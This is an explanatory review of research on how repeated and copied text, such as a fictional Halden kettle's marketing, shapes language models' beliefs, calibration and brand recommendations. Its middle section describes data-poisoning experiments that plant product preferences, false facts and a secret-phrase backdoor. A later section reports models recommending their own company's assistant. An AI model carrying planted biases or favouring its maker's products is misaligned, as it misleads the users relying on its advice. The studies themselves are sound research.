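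A model could label all the examples correctly by judging either truth or plausibility, but the two criteria give opposite answers on the test items. The checkpoints switched repeatedly between the two criteria during pretraining, so more training did not steadily improve their ability to recognize the truth. A related test measured whether a model would do simple arithmetic or continue a pattern in the previous answers. The largest OLMo 3 model scored 81 percent on it after 2.17 trillion tokens, 0 percent after 2.19 trillion and 82 percent after 2.21 trillion.

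Wen and colleagues ruled out several simple explanations. The models' scores on ordinary benchmarks were stable. The switches also appeared in the probabilities the models gave to answers, so scoring each answer as right or wrong did not cause them. A single extra training step made almost no difference. The researchers suspect that simple and more general ways of answering compete for a model's limited capacity, and that recent training text helps determine which one the model uses. In the arithmetic test, they could steer the outcome by choosing what text to train on next.

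They did not test whether repeated text causes a model to favour what sounds true. A claim can sound true because many pages repeat it or because it resembles other true claims. "The quietest kettle on the market", for example, sounds like an ordinary product description even on first reading. Still, OLMo 3's developers had removed most duplicates from its web data, so thorough deduplication does not prevent the switching. The results are also a reason to measure belief at several checkpoints, since a preference that looks firm at one may be gone by the next.

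### What post-training does to confidence

The theory above applies to base models, but most people use post-trained models, and post-training usually makes models overconfident. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compares six base models with their instruction-tuned versions, which developers have trained further on example instructions and answers. Instruction tuning raised accuracy by an average of 3.7 percentage points but raised calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, by 13.1 points. When the questions were in the chat format that assistants use, the increase in calibration error was 15.8 points.

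*Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025) also reports overconfidence after instruction tuning in several open models. Label smoothing, which trains a model to give a little probability to answers other than the one in the example, reduced calibration error with almost no loss of accuracy. So some of the overconfidence comes from instruction tuning rather than from the web text used in pretraining.

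*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) supports this. Researchers told models how often to give each possible answer. Instruction-tuned models from three families matched those frequencies less closely than their base versions, which were not reliable either. But Qwen2.5-Coder, which had trained on trillions of additional tokens without instruction tuning, matched them about as well as its base model.

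This could magnify the effect of copies that survive deduplication. In the first section's example, 180 remaining copies of Halden's release gave the false claim a probability of about 64 percent. A base model that answered in proportion to its probabilities would make the false claim in about 64 of 100 answers. An overconfident assistant might make it nearly every time, and a user who saw only the assistant's answers couldn't tell that the training text contained conflicting claims.

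Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten widely used benchmarks give no credit for "I don't know", so a model scores best on them by always guessing. They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. With a threshold of 90 percent, a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 9. A model that was 64 percent confident in Halden's claim would then do better to say that it didn't know.

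Post-training can directly correct some falsehoods that are repeated in the training data. Kalai and colleagues note that it reduces certain errors base models copy from that data, such as common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. But developers have less reason to check a claim about a single product, such as one brand of kettle.

A confidence threshold would not catch that claim either if it had enough copies. If 9,000 pages made the claim and 100 denied it, a model that matched those frequencies would be 99 percent confident in it, so its wrong answer would pass the 90 percent threshold.

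## Training experiments on repeated false and one-sided claims

The kettle calculations in earlier sections assume that a model believes a claim in proportion to the number of pages that contain it. Several researchers have tested this more directly by training models on known amounts of false or one-sided text and checking which answers the models favored. None of them used real copies of marketing text from a crawl, and some gave each claim a far larger share of the training text than any one company has on the web.

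### Conflicting statements about the same facts

Churina and colleagues, whose measure of belief appears in the first section, took four finished Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and continued their pretraining on short texts about 52 facts. The texts were in the style of encyclopedias, news reports, forum posts, social media captions and academic papers. Some gave the true answer and the rest gave one particular false answer. For example, a false news report about a street hockey tournament says players hit a rubber ball, when the right answer is a puck.

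| Share of texts that were false | How often the models favored the false answer |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% |
| 50% | 27–33% |
| 90% or 100% | over 55%, and about 64% at most |

The paper's abstract puts the rate above 55 percent even when only half the texts were false, but its detailed results don't support that.

These rates may overstate the models' resistance to false text, because typically another 25 to 35 percent of answers matched neither option. Among the remaining answers, 36 to 51 percent were false when half the texts were false, and 7 to 14 percent were false when a tenth of the texts were. The share of false answers was therefore fairly close to the share of false texts, perhaps slightly lower.

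Training lasted 12,000 steps of four texts each, so the models read about 900 texts per fact. When all the texts were false, a shift was visible after about 1,000 steps, or fewer than 80 texts per fact. A model's preference usually stayed the same for a long stretch of training and then flipped within a few checkpoints. Preferences shifted more on well-known, concrete facts than on specialized ones, so being common in the original training data doesn't necessarily protect a fact.

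For a while, the models could generate explanations that supported their new answers. One that had been trained on a false atomic number for helium wrote that helium has four protons. After more than 1,000 steps, the false answers remained, but the explanations became fragments and repeated text. Scores on a commonsense benchmark also fell sharply, much more than in control models that continued training without false texts. When the researchers asked the same questions in Russian, the models gave fewer correct answers than before, but unclear answers were more common than the false one.

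The main limitation is that the training text contained only these 52 facts, so each made up about 2 percent of it. By comparison, 900 copies of a 500-token press release would make up 0.000045 percent of a trillion-token dataset. The experiment shows that the balance between true and false statements matters when a model is trained on little else, but it can't show how many copies a claim needs to influence a model when most of the training text is unrelated.

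### One-sided comparisons in ordinary pretraining text

In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) trained five models, with 604 million to 7 billion parameters, from scratch on 100 billion tokens of ordinary data, into which they mixed short dialogues that made up 0.1 percent of the tokens. For 50 pairs of rival products, the dialogues always favored the same product in each pair, such as HP printers over Epson printers. For another 50 comparisons, they always gave a false answer, such as that Mont Blanc is taller than Mount Everest. The researchers chose the favored products at random, so the products' quality or fame is unlikely to explain any average shift in the models' preferences toward them.

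All 100 comparisons shared the 0.1 percent, so each received about 0.001 percent, or a million tokens. Each comparison had 40 different questions. If a dialogue is about 50 tokens long, the model was trained on each question and its answer roughly 500 times.

The researchers then turned the models into assistants by training them on example answers and then using direct preference optimization, which trains a model to favor the better of two answers. Neither step included the planted dialogues. To test the models, the researchers wrote ten new questions per comparison and checked whether each model gave a higher probability to an answer favoring the promoted option or to one favoring its rival.

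The bias remained after both steps, for products and for false facts. When asked whether Texas is larger than California, a post-trained 7-billion-parameter model answered that Texas is slightly smaller. The paper shows the size of the bias in charts but doesn't state it in the text. It reports no clear relationship between model size and this kind of bias.

The paper also reports that an effect can survive post-training when only 0.001 percent of all tokens are planted, but that result comes from a different test, in which a secret phrase makes the model produce gibberish. The researchers tested product preferences only with a total of 0.1 percent of tokens planted.

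Graf and colleagues ran a similar experiment with smaller models and a range of doses. They trained each model on text about only one pair of rivals, favoring Citroen over Renault, Boeing over Airbus, or Pfizer over Moderna. The text consisted of 40 short dialogues, repeated as often as the dose required, and they tested each model on 20 other dialogues about the same pair. Models trained without this text favored the promoted name 51 to 57 percent of the time. The table shows how many percentage points the planted text added, averaged over the three pairs.

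| Parameters | Base model, 0.001% | Base model, 0.01% | Base model, 0.1% | Post-trained, 0.001% | Post-trained, 0.01% | Post-trained, 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 3.0 | 9.5 | 18.6 | 1.8 | 5.5 | 7.4 |
| 150 million | 4.7 | 16.0 | 20.1 | 3.1 | 5.3 | 5.6 |
| 260 million | 6.5 | 15.1 | 19.6 | 4.2 | 2.9 | 4.9 |
| 709 million | 11.1 | 17.6 | 20.7 | 1.5 | 2.7 | 0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 11.2 | 18.7 | 19.0 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 2.6 |

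In the largest base model, planted text that made up one token in every 100,000 moved the preference by 11.2 points. A hundred times as much planted text moved it by only 19.0 points.

The amount of planted text seems to be a better predictor of how far a base model shifts than the text's share of the dataset. Larger models seem more easily swayed at the lowest dose, but Graf and colleagues trained every model on about 40 tokens per parameter, so the larger models also received more planted text at the same percentage. The 65-million-parameter model at 0.01 percent and the 709-million-parameter model at 0.001 percent were both trained on a little under 300,000 planted tokens, and they shifted by 9.5 and 11.1 points. At ten times those doses, they shifted by 18.6 and 17.6 points. The pattern isn't exact, since 600,000 tokens moved the 150-million-parameter model by 16.0 points while 520,000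 moved the largest model by 11.2. If this holds for much larger models, adding unrelated text to a training set would do little to dilute a marketing campaign.

The largest model's lowest dose, 520,000 tokens, is about as much text as 900 copies of a 580-token press release. But the dialogues state their claim far more often in the same amount of text. At about 60 tokens each, nearly 9,000 dialogues would fit in that dose, and the examples in the paper each state the preference at least twice. A press release might state its main claim once or twice in several hundred words, and it rarely names a rival.

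### How much survives post-training

Post-training removed most of the shift in Graf and colleagues' larger models. At the highest dose, the smallest model kept about 40 percent of it, while the two largest kept less than 15 percent. The shift remaining in the 1.3-billion-parameter model (2.3, 3.3 and 2.6 points) did not rise steadily with the dose. With only three pairs of names and 20 test questions for each, differences this small could be partly due to chance.

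The planted text's format also made a difference. Without speaker labels, the text still shifted the 1.3-billion-parameter base model by 18.2 points at the highest dose, but after post-training the shift was −0.3 points, effectively zero. Shops and news sites publish text closer to this unlabelled format, so the dialogue results may overstate how well the effect of ordinary marketing would persist through post-training.

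Zhang and colleagues concluded that the bias persists, but they call an effect persistent if they can still measure it after post-training. A remaining shift of two or three points could meet that standard, so the two studies disagree less than this conclusion suggests. Zhang and colleagues also didn't quantify the bias before post-training, so no one can calculate what fraction of it survived.

The two papers do seem to disagree about model size. If the trend in Graf and colleagues' results continued, almost no effect would remain in a 7-billion-parameter model, yet Zhang and colleagues still found a bias at that size. Neither paper explains this. A larger dose is an unlikely reason, because Zhang and colleagues used about a million tokens per comparison, near the low end of what Graf and colleagues' largest model read. Nor did Zhang and colleagues use fewer post-training stages, since they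 added preference optimization, while Graf and colleagues only trained on example answers.

The content of the post-training data is a more plausible explanation. Zhang and colleagues used OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations written by volunteers, and responses that people had preferred in an older safety dataset. Graf and colleagues trained twice on the chat and safety parts of a newer dataset made for Olmo 3. One kind of post-training may overwrite more of what a model learned earlier. Zhang and colleagues also averaged over many more comparisons, which makes a small bias easier to detect. Someone could separate these explanations by putting the same base models through both kinds of post-training and giving them the same test.

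Both studies also leave out competing advertising. Almost all the planted text took one side, whereas Renault advertises too, and its resellers copy its text. Both tests also make the model choose between two named options, so the results might not predict its answer to a customer who asks for a good family car without naming a brand.

### Scattered errors and copied errors

The number of false pages may matter less than whether they all contain the same mistake. Suppose 500 web pages give the right wattage for the Halden K2 and 500 give a wrong one. If the wrong pages contain unrelated typing errors, each wrong figure appears on only a few pages, so the right figure is easily the most common. If all 500 repeat one misprint from the manufacturer, the right and wrong figures are equally common.

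Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small models from scratch on 5,000 mathematics problems, each with one correct worked solution and one wrong one. In one dataset, each wrong solution contained a random error. In another, all the wrong solutions to a given type of problem followed the same false rule.

The usual test compares the probability of the correct solution with that of a single wrong one, which can be misleading. Suppose an error can take ten forms, and a model gives 50 percent of its probability to the correct solution and 5 percent to each wrong one. The correct solution beats any single wrong one by ten to one, even though the model has only matched the frequencies and has no preference for the truth. Krestnikov therefore adds up all the errors that could have occurred:

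share = P(correct) / [P(correct) + sum of P(each possible error)].

A model that only matches frequencies has a share of 50 percent, however many forms the errors take.

With random errors, the correct solution's share was 59.0 percent in the largest of the four original models, which had 86 million parameters. Counting only the wrong solution that appeared in the training data would have given 77.6 percent. The three smaller models scored below 50 percent, partly because small models assign probability to wrong solutions that were not in their training data. In later tests on models of 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, the share was 54.5 to 56.8 percent, which indicates a modest preference for the truth.

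With one consistent false rule, the preference for correct solutions disappeared. The correct share was 43.5 to 48.8 percent across the four original model sizes. The wrong solutions were slightly shorter on average, which tends to raise their probability, so a share below 50 percent doesn't mean that the models preferred the false rule. For solutions of equal length, the share was 46.7 to 49.3 percent, and the larger models stayed within a percentage point of 50.

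Krestnikov also made the false rule more common than the true one. The false solution won 72 percent of the comparisons when 60 percent of the solutions followed the false rule, and 90 percent when 80 percent did. These comparisons are fair because the false rule produces only one wrong solution per problem.

The models also did better at writing out solutions when the errors in their training data were random. At 86 million parameters, models trained on random errors solved 52.8 percent of problems, compared with 35.5 percent for models trained on errors that followed a consistent rule. When wrong answers vary, the correct answer can be the most probable one, so a model that writes the most probable answer can be right even if it has no tendency to favor true answers.

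In an experiment with ordinary language, Krestnikov replaced names in Wikipedia paragraphs according to a fixed scheme, so that every "France" became "Japan" and every "Paris" became "Tokyo". Models trained on equal amounts of original and altered text favored the original in 45.9 to 48.7 percent of comparisons, so they didn't filter out these errors either.

A widely copied sales claim resembles the consistent false rule in having only one version, but that a model would treat them alike is an inference. A false rule helps a model predict the wrong solutions to thousands of different problems, while "the quietest kettle on the market" helps it predict little beyond other copies of the same text. A model can also learn the rules that produce correct solutions, but no such rule identifies the quietest kettle. Even in mathematics, consistent errors did not always remove the preference for correct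 solutions. With one false rule that changed only the first multiplication in a solution, the correct share was 55.6 percent at 86 million parameters. Krestnikov has no tested explanation for this exception and makes no claims about commercial models.

The wattage example requires less inference because it depends only on counting. Copying makes all the wrong pages give the same figure, whereas independent mistakes would spread them across many different figures.

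### Learning which text to distrust

If a page says that Rome is the capital of France, its next statement may be wrong too. A model can therefore predict the rest of the page better by giving correct statements a lower probability after such an error. Ordinary pretraining rewards this, even though no one labels the pages as true or false.

In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) reproduced the process in a very small model. Each training example contained two facts, which were either both correct or both replaced at random. In the main experiment, 99 percent of the examples were correct. The model memorized the facts within about 1,000 training batches, but its internal activity began to separate true examples from false ones only after about 7,500. At about the same time, it became less confident of the correct second fact when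 the first was wrong.

Errors in the preceding text also affect Llama 3 8B, a much larger model trained on ordinary text. When researchers gave it sentences about the languages people speak, it assigned the correct ending of the next sentence a probability about 4.55 times lower after two false sentences than after two true ones. So a model can predict false statements where the surrounding text is unreliable and may still give the right answer elsewhere.

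All this depends on false statements occurring together. Ravfogel and colleagues tested that on 2,913 news articles in which annotators had labeled about 71,000 mentions of events. A mention was labeled false if the article reported that the event had not happened, as when a newspaper correctly reports that a strike did not take place. Two mentions from the same article were both labeled false about twice as often as chance would predict. This shows that reports of events not happening cluster, which is only indirect evidence about whether false claims do.

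Sales text may be especially hard to recognize this way. A product page can give a kettle's correct capacity, wattage and dimensions but make one false claim about its noise. The true specifications would make the page look reliable.

Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, directly tested whether a model learns less from an unreliable source, rather than just whether it notices the unreliability. They gave famous people made-up names and trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on statements that linked each made-up name to a person. Each statement began with one of two random strings of letters, used as source labels. Statements with the first label agreed with a set of questions and answers in the same training data, and statements with the second contradicted them.

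The researchers then trained the model on new statements about other people, this time without questions and answers. The model later answered questions better when the new statement had carried the reliable label. The labels had no meaning of their own, so the model must have learned the difference from the earlier training. The dataset was artificial and the effects were small, but they grew with model size and became noticeable at about a billion parameters.

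Web pages don't come with such labels, but their style can have a similar effect. For *Formality is Favored* (2024), Li, Cao and colleagues invented 1,000 people and wrote conflicting biographies of each in different styles. After training on equal numbers of both versions, Llama 2 7B favored details from newspaper-style text over those from social media posts in 60.7 percent of tests, and over those from novel-style text in 63.9 percent. It favored details from correctly spelled text over those from misspelled text in 59.5 percent.

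To find out where such preferences come from, Li and colleagues added the names of invented newspapers to some biographies and varied how often other texts agreed with each newspaper. The model favored the newspaper that agreed more often with the rest of the data, even about people whom no other text described. It had almost no preference when the newspapers had equal support.

Copied marketing could exploit both preferences. Press releases imitate news writing and usually have few spelling errors. If hundreds of resellers repeat whatever Halden publishes, Halden looks like a source that the rest of the web confirms. The researchers did not test copies of this kind, but Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that widespread texts that seem to consistently support each other, such as conspiracy theories, could mislead a model about which sources to trust.

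Developers could add the website's name to each training document, as *Physics of Language Models* (2024) recommends. In its experiments, seven eighths of the training data was junk. When the junk consisted of random facts, models stored far fewer useful facts unless they trained much longer. Marking the useful documents helped, and models learned which sources were rich in knowledge without being told. A website's name would help a model discount a site full of copied listings, but it wouldn't show that 900 respectable shops had all used the same press release.

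### When a correction repeats the claim

Reviewers who dispute an advert usually have to repeat its claims. The kettle calculations count each denial as evidence against Halden's claim, but training on a denial may not weaken a model's belief in the claim. In *Negation Neglect*, Mayne, McKinney and colleagues (2026) found that fine-tuning models on documents that flag a claim as false can make the models believe it.

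The wording of the denial may matter. In a discussion of *Negation Neglect* on the forum LessWrong, one commenter noted that models seem to learn very different things from "The following is false: X is Y" and "X is not Y". If so, a review that says "the K2 is not the quietest kettle" could weaken a model's belief in the claim, while one that quotes Halden's slogan at length under a warning could have the same effect as another copy of the slogan. Fine-tuning on many such documents is also a harsher test than training on a few among billions of other pages, but the result is still a reason not to assume that 100 critical reviews cancel 100 copies of an advert.

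### Repetition within a prompt

Copies can also affect a model after training, when they appear in its prompt. An assistant that searches the web, for example, might add the same product description from several shops to its prompt. The copies don't change what the model has learned, and their effect ends once they are no longer in the prompt.

In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open models conflicting tables of facts about invented people, products and organizations. When each source supplied one table, the models generally favored governments most, followed by newspapers, then individuals and social media users. But when the researchers showed the same table from a social media user twice, all 13 models favored it over the government's. The repetition moved their preference by an average of 30 percentage points.

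Real agreement between sources had much less influence than repeated text. When the researchers showed the table once, with the names of two users who supported the claim above it, the preference moved by about 6 points and the models still favored the government. Showing the table separately for each user moved the preference by about 34 points. Telling the models not to be influenced by repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore their original preferences. Further training worked better in the one small model the researchers tried, cutting the effect by 78 to 79 percent when they also asked the model to consider the credibility of its sources.

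Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák (2026), in *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?*, found that the effect of repetition varied by model. They had four models act as social media users and read five news feeds in a row, with one statement repeated in every feed. The models then rated that statement and three new ones. Gemma 3 4B rated the repeated statement as more true, while Qwen2.5 7B rated it higher on every measure, including interest and importance. Llama 3.1 8B rated it as slightly more true but lower on other measures. Repetition did not affect GPT-5-nano's truth ratings.

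Differences between the tasks may explain some of this. Schuster and colleagues made models choose between two conflicting answers with no other information, whereas Bouleimen and colleagues asked models to rate a single statement, which a model can compare with what it learned in training. A shopper's question about an unfamiliar kettle is closer to the first task, because the retrieved pages may be the model's only information about the product.

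## Tests of which brands released models recommend

In the training experiments, researchers chose the models' training text. They usually can't do that with a released model, but they can ask it which running shoe or laptop to buy and compare its answers with how well known each brand is. Models often don't favor the most written-about brands, so the amount of text about a brand doesn't by itself determine what they recommend.

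The amount of training text that mentions a brand seems to affect how popular a model rates it. Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026), in *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, counted how often 2,000 entities (people, places, organizations, works of art and products) occur in the 7.4 trillion tokens of OLMo's training data. They asked two OLMo models which entity was more popular in every pair of the same type. For the 400 products, the ranking from the models' answers correlated with the ranking by count at 0.645 for the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.722 for the 32-billion-parameter one. A correlation of 1 would mean identical rankings.

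These figures probably overstate the link because the researchers used only the 200 products with the highest counts and the 200 with the lowest from a sample of 5,000. Among the 200 most frequent products alone, the correlations were 0.393 and 0.434.

### Nike when naming, Brooks when recommending

A model can identify a brand as popular and still recommend another. Parikh (2026), in *How Language Models Learn Taste*, asked 102 models about 42 product and service categories in several ways. In three of the questions, Parikh told the model to name, choose or recommend one brand and reply with only its name. In a fourth test, a short conversation, Parikh asked for a recommendation and then added, "Which one would you pick?" Each model answered the single questions eight times per category and had the conversation four times.

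| Request | How often a model gives the brand it usually names | Categories, out of 42, where the models' most common brand differs from the one they name |
|---|---|---|
| Name a brand | 89% | 0 |
| Choose a brand | 73% | 6 |
| Recommend a brand | 57% | 16 |
| Recommend brands, then pick one | 31% | 26 |

For running shoes, the models most often named Nike but picked Brooks. They also named Chrome but picked Firefox, named Delta but picked Singapore Airlines, and named Walmart but picked Aldi. The named brands are market leaders. Most of the picked brands are smaller and have a specialist following, though the picks also include Apple laptops and Sony cameras.

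The models switched to the same new brands, so random variation can't explain the change. The most common brand received 76 percent of the answers when models named a single brand and 60 to 69 percent in the other tests. The models still listed the market leaders. In the conversations, the brand a model usually named was in its list of recommendations 83 percent of the time. It came first in 60 percent of those lists, but the model picked it from only 37 percent of them, compared with about 30 percent if it had picked at random.

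The results for AI assistants, one of the 26 categories, partly reflect models favoring their own company's product. Anthropic's models recommended Claude in 92 percent of their answers, compared with 15 percent for other companies' models. Parikh found no such favoritism for the companies' other products, and Google's models recommended Chrome and Google search less often than other models did.

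### Where the switch happens

To find out when models acquire these preferences, Parikh tested three models whose developers had released a copy from every stage of training: Tulu 3 8B, OLMo 3 7B and OLMo 3.1 32B. All three went through pretraining, then training on example answers, direct preference optimization and finally reinforcement learning.

Because base models can't reliably answer requests for advice, Parikh gave them sentences to complete. Given "If you want a good web browser, I recommend", Tulu's base model continued with Firefox in 13 of 20 attempts. Given "A well-known web browser is", it continued with Chrome in 10. Parikh repeated this for the 16 categories in which models recommend a different brand from the one they name. Phrasing the sentence as advice raised the recommended brand's share in 7 to 10 categories, depending on the model, and lowered it in at most one. The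 models had therefore already learned to connect certain brands with advice from pretraining text.

Parikh then gave every stage the same lists of three brands and compared the probabilities of the picked brand and the named brand. The table covers the 26 categories where the two brands differ. A figure of 50 percent would mean that the model gave both equal probability.

| Model | Picked brand's share, base model | After example answers | Change from preference optimization (90% interval) |
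|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 58% | 52% | +24 points (16 to 33) |
| Tulu 3 8B | 54% | 58% | +11 points (6 to 16) |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 63% | 57% | +16 points (7 to 25) |

Reinforcement learning barely changed the shares. For OLMo 3 7B, the timing of the rise is less certain than it appears in the table. When Parikh had that model write out its picks from lists of its own recommendations, the picked brand's share rose only from 34 to 36 percent at preference optimization, then to 42 percent after reinforcement learning.

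The preference data almost never mentioned these brands, so praise in that data is unlikely to explain the models' choices. OLMo 3's data contain 260,000 pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer. For requests for a recommendation in the 26 categories, the preferred answers put the picked brand first 3 times and the rejected answers did so once. Preference optimization also changed choices unrelated to brands. When OLMo 3 7B had to choose a sauce, the probability of pesto rose from 5 percent in the base model to 27 percent after training on example answers and 67 percent after preference optimization.

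Parikh suspects that models pick up brand preferences from other models that judge which answers are better. OpenAI's GPT-4o rated the answers in Tulu's preference data, and preference optimization moved Tulu's picks toward the brands GPT-4o recommends by 8 points (90% interval 2 to 14). However, Parikh had to use a later version of GPT-4o than the one that rated the data. In half of OLMo 3's pairs, the preferred answer came from Qwen 3 32B, but the OLMo models did not move measurably toward the brands Qwen recommends most. All three models come from one lab and share much of their training recipe, so other labs' models may have reached similar picks for other reasons.

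How often a brand occurs in the training text therefore helps determine whether a model names it. Whether the model recommends the brand also depends on whether the text connects it with advice, and on general preferences that the model acquires in post-training. Hundreds of copies of a specification sheet for the Halden K2 kettle might make a model more likely to name the kettle but no more likely to recommend it. Copies of an affiliate's "ten best kettles" article seem more likely to do both, although Parikh did not test which kinds of text create the link with advice.

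### How much a familiar name is worth

Parikh's questions gave no information about the products. When a prompt does describe them, a well-known name can decide the recommendation, but only if the products are otherwise almost equal. In *Incumbent Advantage*, Chu and Hou (2026) gave GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 3 Flash lists of ten skincare products with the same price, rating, number of reviews and ingredients. One product had a real brand name, such as CeraVe, and nine had invented names. The models recommended the real brand in all 670 valid trials.

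The real brands' advantage nearly vanished when an invented brand was clearly better. In a choice between two products, the models picked the real brand only 1.7 to 4.6 percent of the time if it had worse specifications. The researchers also ran 9,220 trials with smaller differences and estimated that, on average, an invented brand needed a rating 0.075 stars higher, or a price 7.3 percent lower, to win half the time. The models differed widely. With the smallest rating advantage tested, the invented brand won 92 percent of the time with GPT-4o-mini and 83 percent with Gemini, but only 22 percent with Claude.

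Ratings, prices and reviews explained 82.4 percent of the variation in how the models ranked products in another 14,395 trials, and brand explained 1.2 percent. These shares depend on the products tested, which ranged from clearly good to clearly bad. Among products of medium quality, real brands ranked 1.50 out of 10 on average, and invented brands ranked 5.62.

A smaller test with USB cables and batteries gave a similar pattern. The Anker cable was harder to beat than the Duracell batteries. Chu and Hou think this may be because Anker has a stronger presence in training data, but they did not measure that. They also note that a brand name stands for everything a model has learned about the brand, including what customers say about it, and that they did not separate the effect of those associations from that of how often the name occurs.

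These models may have been avoiding unfamiliar names rather than favoring famous ones. Chu and Hou argue against this because a small advantage was enough for an invented brand to win. That result rules out a strong penalty for unknown names, but a mild one would produce the same results.

In *The Popular Get More Popular*, Monaco, Lenti and Pierri (2026) had four models rank five product pages for each of 24 shopping questions. They changed the brand and product names on one page and left the rest of its text alone. That page had an average rank of 3.21 with its real names and 3.65 with invented ones, which is 0.44 places lower. With a lesser-known real brand, the page ranked 0.19 places higher than with an invented one. Replacing the lesser-known brand with one at least four times as popular raised the page by only 0.05 places, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

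So a model's recommendations may depend more on whether it recognizes a name than on how famous the name is. If so, copies of Halden's marketing could help until a model recognizes the brand, and further copies might then add little. This is an inference, because neither experiment varied the number of pages about a brand in the training data.

Sales copy in the prompt could also outweigh a familiar name. When Chu and Hou added a made-up clinical trial to an invented brand's description, that brand beat the real one in 73.3 percent of choices between otherwise identical products. With a claim of limited stock instead, it won only 11.6 percent. But when all nine invented brands in a list of ten cited the same sort of trial, the models chose the real brand 93.8 percent of the time. Monaco and colleagues found that rewriting pages to be more persuasive or better organized, without adding any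 facts, made almost no difference to the rankings.

### Which brands appear in open-ended answers

Other researchers have asked models open questions and compared the brands in the answers with outside measures of success. In *Who Owns the AI Recommendation?*, Żatuchin (2026) asked GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Perplexity's sonar-pro 250 questions about five industries and checked which of 50 brands they mentioned. Each system answered every question five times in February 2026, which gave 3,614 usable answers, and five times in September, which gave 3,750.

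Bigger companies appeared more often in the answers. The correlation between a brand's size rank within its industry and its rank by share of answers was 0.635 in February and 0.616 in September. But in February the largest company came first in only two of the five industries. Among software companies, HubSpot came first, although its revenue was less than a tenth of Salesforce's. The three systems gave the same top brand for 57.2 percent of questions in February and 60.8 percent in September.

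These counts of mentions are weak evidence of endorsement. A similar count in *Forecasting Brand Mentions in LLM Answers* (2026) includes negative remarks and names inside web addresses. In the first version of Żatuchin's study, a search for "ey" anywhere in the text counted words such as "they" as mentions of the accounting firm EY. Correcting this cut EY's total from 2,912 answers to 437. Also, 55 of the study's 250 questions named one of the brands. Żatuchin is affiliated with Rankfor.AI, which makes tools for tracking brands in AI answers, but states that the company had no influence on the study.

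In *Evaluating Brand Retrieval and Ranking in Large Language Model Recommendations*, Malthouse, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared possible explanations for a brand's success. They asked six models, with web search turned off, for up to five brands of cordless drill, hiking jacket, coffee maker, cat food or boat cruise. Each model answered 40 times per category, which gave 1,200 lists. A brand scored 1 for first place, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on, or 0 if it was absent. The researchers then averaged these scores.

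Many established brands never appeared, including Black+Decker drills and Braun and Philips coffee makers. For 82 brands, the researchers compared the scores with advertising spending, press mentions, online conversation, Google searches and Wikipedia views. Each measure correlated positively with the scores on its own. In a statistical model for overlapping measures, Google searches were the best predictor, followed by online conversation, and the other three added very little. In a simpler model, press mentions were also a significant predictor, so only the top ranking of Google searches is secure. Malthouse and colleagues make no claim about causes.

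Malthouse and colleagues see little sign that models favor popular brands, whereas Monaco and colleagues conclude that models do. Most of this disagreement comes from how they define popularity. Malthouse and colleagues used a brand salience score from the research company Kantar, while Monaco and colleagues used the number of Google searches. The number of Google searches was the best predictor in both studies.

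Malthouse and colleagues also tested whether the models had learned about the brands they didn't recommend. No model suggested Craftsman drills when asked only for a cordless drill. Craftsman appeared in 35.4 percent of lists when prompts described a buyer the brand might suit, and in 81.3 percent when prompts used language from its marketing. The corresponding figures for L.L.Bean hiking jackets were 0, 5.4 and 88.5 percent. The models had evidently learned to connect each brand with something close to the image it promotes. They could have learned this from the company's pages, from resellers' copies or from reviews that describe the products in similar terms.

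### Answers with web search on and off

An assistant that searches the web can recommend a brand because of a page it has just found, so its answer is weaker evidence of what it learned in training. Monaco and colleagues compared answers with and without web search by putting 80 shopping questions in Italian to three systems, from OpenAI, Google and Perplexity. With search on and again with it off, they asked each system every question ten times without context and ten times after each of three descriptions of a buyer. This gave 19,200 answers, which mentioned 1,176 brands often enough to analyze.

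Popular brands had almost the same advantage whether search was on or off. A brand with ten times as many Google searches as another appeared in 0.87 more answers per hundred with search off and 0.89 more with it on. With search on, the most popular fifth of brands appeared 1.4 to 2.8 times as often as the average brand, depending on the system and on whether the researchers counted mentions or links to the brand's site. These figures leave out brands that the systems rarely or never mentioned, so they don't measure how hard it is for a brand to appear at all.

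One reason may be that a model's search queries draw on what it learned in training. In the travel questions, 45 percent of the most popular brands that OpenAI's system mentioned were already in its first search query, before it had any results. For the least popular brands, the share was 7 percent. Some models also don't always search when they can. Google's system searched in only 44 percent of the answers for which it had the option, and when Parikh gave Claude Opus 5.5 web search, the model answered all 42 brand questions without searching.

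Retrieved pages still affect which brands models recommend. Monaco and colleagues found that when a system ran similar searches for the same question, it also tended to mention the same brands. Chu and Hou tested the effect of retrieval with a simple search tool that chose product descriptions by their similarity to the request. The models always recommended the real brand when the tool passed on all ten descriptions, but never when it passed on only five, which never included the real brand. Commercial search systems are more complicated, but they also have to find a page about a brand before the brand's reputation with the model can help.

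### Separating copies from popularity

None of these studies can show whether repeated seller text causes a model to recommend a brand. A kettle that sells well has more reseller pages, but it also attracts more searches, independent reviews and news coverage. Among the products that Mozafari and colleagues studied, even the number of times a product occurred in the training data had a correlation of 0.688 with its Wikipedia views. Famous brands could therefore do well in every audit even if reseller pages had no effect on the models.

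Quality is another possible cause. DeWalt drills came first in Malthouse and colleagues' lists, perhaps because people who use drills for a living praise them online. Controlling for quality would require an independent measure, and those are hard to get. In *Can LLMs Give Good Product Advice?*, Hallak, Ziser and Chechik (2026) took 3,129 car recommendations written for people who had asked for a particular type of transmission or drivetrain. They could check only 390 of them against that one requirement. Comparing a model's answers with what people recommend online doesn't solve this, because several cars may suit the same buyer and the online advice may be poor.

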